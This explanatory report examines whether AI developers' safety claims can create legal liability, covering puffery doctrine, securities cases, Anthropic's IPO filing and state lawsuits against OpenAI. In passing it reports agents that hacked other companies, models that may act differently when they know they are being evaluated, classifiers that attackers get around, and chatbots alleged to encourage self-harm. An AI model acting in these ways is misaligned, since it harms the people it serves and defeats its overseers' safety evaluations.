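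| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A material misstatement to investors | Penalties and court orders |

A competitor may be best placed to challenge a developer's claim to lead the industry on safety. It knows its own failure rate, and in a lawsuit it could demand the other company's test results. However, it normally has to prove that the claim is false, not just unsupported. It would also have to disclose its own records, which may be one reason frontier developers have not challenged each other's slogans.

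### "Leading" in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) requires an advertiser to hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before publishing it. The ASA has often read "the leading" as a claim to sell the most, which an advertiser must support with figures for the whole market. "A leading" is easier to defend, because several companies can be near the top. Sales figures wouldn't support a claim about leading safeguards, so an AI developer would need to compare its safeguards with its competitors'.

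British advertising rules also require advertisers who compare themselves with identifiable competitors to give people enough information to check the comparison, or tell them where to find it. That is more than American law usually requires, and it would be a sensible condition for any claim to lead on safety. The ASA can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't fine anyone. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair practices towards consumers.

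The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from giving false information, or presenting true information deceptively, about subjects such as a product's risks if this is likely to change the average consumer's decision. It allows ordinary exaggeration that nobody would take literally. Courts and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims, and may treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Because the directive protects consumers, it would help someone who subscribes to a chatbot more than a bank that licenses one.

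### When a safety claim misleads investors

American securities law distinguishes facts from puffery in much the same way. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a claim based on a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance because it considered them too generic for investors to rely on. The result is usually different when a company gives figures, describes what a safeguard covers or knows something that contradicts its reassurance.

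Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that safety came first and reported lower injury rates than the industry's. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that the injury figures were inaccurate and that Massey had concealed a poor record of safety violations. In March 2012 a federal judge let the case proceed because safety was important to investors in a company whose mines regulators could close, and because Massey had supported its general assurances with specific figures that investors could take seriously. The company's new owner later settled for $265 million, so there was no trial on whether the statements were false.

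BP's shareholders also got part of their case past the first stage after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. A federal court in Houston dismissed many of their claims, but allowed those that alleged BP had described its safety-management system without making clear that it didn't cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it praised its weapons filter without mentioning that one of its products ran without it. However, shareholders who had bought before the explosion never won permission to sue as a class, which limited the value of getting past the first stage.

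A claim that sounds like a slogan can still mislead if the company knows about a specific danger. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, Boeing issued a press release calling the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that one of the plane's flight-control systems posed a safety problem and had begun redesigning that system. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it claimed "industry-leading safeguards" just after its staff had found a universal jailbreak.

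The SEC brought its first cases over "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, paid $225,000 after claiming to use its clients' data in its AI models when it didn't. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties were small, and both cases concerned what the companies' technology did. Neither case established how the SEC would treat a claim to have the best safeguards, although Global Predictions was penalized partly for a claim about its place in the industry.

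### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its initial public offering, became public in October 2026. People who buy shares in such an offering have stronger rights than most investors, because the company can be liable for a material misstatement in the S-1 even if it made an honest mistake. The legal protection that public companies usually get for forecasts also doesn't apply to an initial public offering. A prediction such as "we expect to lead the industry" would therefore be riskier in an S-1 than in a safety policy, though courts still consider clear warnings that accompany a forecast.

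Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's founders, in a letter to prospective shareholders, call the company "a deeply values-driven organization" that they started partly to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Anthropic also describes strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes that limit who can use certain abilities. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reads the filing as suggesting that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the risks, but the phrase it quotes, a "different approach from that of a typical company", is a much weaker claim. A court would probably regard "values-driven" as puffery, but whether the access programmes exist and work as described is a question of fact.

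The risk factors take up 93 of the document's 335 pages. They qualify the safety claims heavily:

| What Anthropic says about its position | What the risk factors add |
|---|---|
| It has strict guardrails against misuse | Attackers may get around its classifiers and monitoring, which may also become outdated or be switched off by accident |
| It limits access through trusted programmes | Checks on customers vary between the channels through which they reach its models |
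| It judges whether each model is safe enough to release | It may fail to identify abilities that it should restrict, and can't guarantee that its safeguards are adequate |
| It exists partly to avoid AI's dangers | Its models may develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them |

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the warnings about guardrails, customer checks and release decisions. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote another warning from an earlier draft of the filing, in which the company admits that models' awareness of being evaluated "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

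Investors can sometimes sue a company despite its long warnings. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for warning that privacy and security problems could occur when it allegedly already knew of a serious one. Anthropic could face the same criticism if a safeguard had been switched off by accident before it warned that this "may" happen. Disclosing real incidents reduces this risk. The S-1 describes a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-backed group used Claude Code against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases.

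Accurate warnings can also give a misleading overall picture. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", partly because it mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought it also downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The following month, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for competitors. In that respect at least, the filing made Anthropic look less cautious to investors than it later proved to be.

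Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that OpenAI is also preparing to list its shares. There doesn't appear to be a public prospectus yet. When one comes out, its risk factors will be worth comparing with the safety claims that several states are now challenging in court.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman. Its allegations remain unproven. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges a wide range of statements, and the case against some is stronger than against others.

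OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is probably puffery. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is an exaggeration that a court might also dismiss, though some users could take it as a promise of reliable answers. OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on certain data science tasks is testable. Its assurance to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers can also be tested, with more effort. This assurance is the most important of these claims because parents rarely see the conversations and have to rely on what the company tells them.

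Florida's evidence is uneven too. The state cites a finding that AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news, and another that chatbots often supported harmful ideas from simulated teenagers. Both studies covered several companies' products, so their averages don't show how often ChatGPT fails. Florida's claims about particular features are easier to check. It alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification. OpenAI has replied that it predicts users' ages and gives a more protected version to anyone whose age it isn't confident about. Both could be right, since predicting someone's age is different from verifying it. OpenAI's records would show what the prediction tool did on a given date.

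In the same reply, OpenAI said it had "put in place industry leading protections and policies" for minors, as Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports. The company listed the age-prediction tool, the protected version and controls for parents, but didn't compare them with any other company's. Anyone challenging the statement would have to show that it was a factual claim and that OpenAI had no adequate basis for it. Proof that ChatGPT harmed some teenagers wouldn't be enough, because competitors' protections might all be worse.

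Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The total would depend largely on what counts as one violation. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 of them as separate violations, the maximum would be $200 million, far more than California's $1 million for a single false statement about catastrophic risk.

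So far the parties have argued mostly about procedure. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal law on children's privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law (WQCS, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September the judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

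Florida then asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. The injunction would also bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

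### Ten more states

In August 2026, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack until it could show it had them under control (Iowa Attorney General (2026)). Six of the fifteen were among the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October. Texas and Oregon followed separately.

| State | Main legal claims | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
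| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (14 October) | Consumer protection laws and public nuisance | Civil penalties, damages, an end to misleading safety claims and changes to ChatGPT; some also want OpenAI to delete minors' data |
| Texas (later) | Deceptive Trade Practices–Consumer Protection Act | Court orders and financial penalties |
| Oregon (17 November) | Unlawful Trade Practices Act, negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance | At least $2.035 billion, plus civil penalties |

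The eight states each filed in their own courts, which means those courts could reach different conclusions about the same statement. The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. The complaints describe conversations in which the chatbot allegedly gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions or encouraged self-harm. They also mention the families who have sued OpenAI over relatives' deaths. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) points out that those families' allegations don't establish that the company is liable.

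The states' allegation about testing is the closest to the safety claims that frontier developers usually make. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. "Adequate" is vague, but a court can find out which tests OpenAI ran, what the results were and who approved the product's release.

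Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and safe while releasing an "undertrained" product without adequate guardrails, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. The state has also sued Altman personally.

Oregon has the most specific test result. Its lawsuit against OpenAI cites a study of ChatGPT for Teens by Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The study used more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and the product offered no source of help 25% of the time. With 200 independent prompts, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, too small for chance to explain the failures. But the group chose the prompts, so the result doesn't show how often real teenagers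 in a crisis get no help.

Oregon's $2 billion figure is less convincing. It reflects the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it, whether or not they or their parents ever saw a safety claim. That may suit a public nuisance case, which concerns harm to the community, but it does little to show how much damage a false statement did.

OpenAI told reporters that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its parental controls, break reminders and protections for young users. In reply to Texas, it said it had worked with experts on ChatGPT's safeguards, and offered to help states write rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". On the agents that hacked other companies, it said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. None of the ten cases appears to have produced a ruling on the facts.

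### What the FTC has confirmed

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been running for weeks and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC doesn't appear to have accused any of these companies of making a false safety claim, and an inquiry can end without a case. The inquiry's main advantage over the state suits is that it covers several developers, so the FTC could ask each one what evidence it had about competitors when it called its safeguards industry-leading. If the FTC then acted against one of them, the order would probably restrict what the company could claim, as Workado's did, with no fine at first.

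### Judging old statements and current safeguards

Courts are well suited to deciding whether a statement was misleading when a company made it, because the wording and date are fixed and lawyers can demand drafts, test results and internal messages, and question staff under oath. This evidence can show, for example, that an executive approved the word "safe" a week after reading a bad test report, which an outsider could not learn by testing the product.

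A court is much less able to judge whether a filter works today. OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Arab News notes that all the incidents in the eight states' suits may date from before then. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is safer. They would need new tests to support that claim, and OpenAI could change the product again before a trial.

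Cases move slowly even when they go well. Massey's shareholders waited almost two years after the explosion for a ruling that their case could proceed. An AI developer that releases a major model about every 110 days would release six or seven in that time.

Some of the remedies would make judges decide questions that researchers haven't settled. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states want to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for such alignment. A judge could appoint experts or an outside monitor, but the court would then depend on the same few evaluators as everyone else. A court could far more easily enforce an order that bars a developer from claiming its filter stops 99% of attacks unless a recent independent test supports the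 claim.

### Does liability make companies honest or quiet?

There is some evidence that lawsuits, and the threat of them, improve companies' products as well as their statements. Anthropic was unusually frank about the weaknesses of its guardrails in the S-1, the document in which a misstatement would cost it most. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. Publicity about the case may have mattered as much as the lawsuit. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections for young users of Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement.

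But the states have also used OpenAI's candour against it. In its complaint, Oregon quotes Altman's public statement that some young people rely on ChatGPT too much and that this "feels really bad to me". Florida based part of its request for an injunction on recent warnings by Altman and other executives about how fast AI is advancing, and told the court that OpenAI "admit[s]" it doesn't fully know how its service works. The states can legitimately use these statements, since they help to show what the company knew, but a company lawyer who read the filings would probably advise executives to keep such worries to themselves.

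Anthropic's draft prospectus may reflect the same caution. Wang and Soni found that it didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research. Earlier that month, Anthropic had volunteered that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one sample week. The company may have left out a spending figure because of legal risk, or because safety spending is hard to define. There is no good evidence yet that frontier developers as a group have published less because of the lawsuits.

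The larger problem is that the puffery rule, like the state laws on safety frameworks, favours vague wording over precise wording. Courts could reduce this effect by treating "industry-leading" as a factual claim whenever a company uses it to describe safeguards against serious harm, but they can't stop a company from dropping the claim and publishing nothing in its place.
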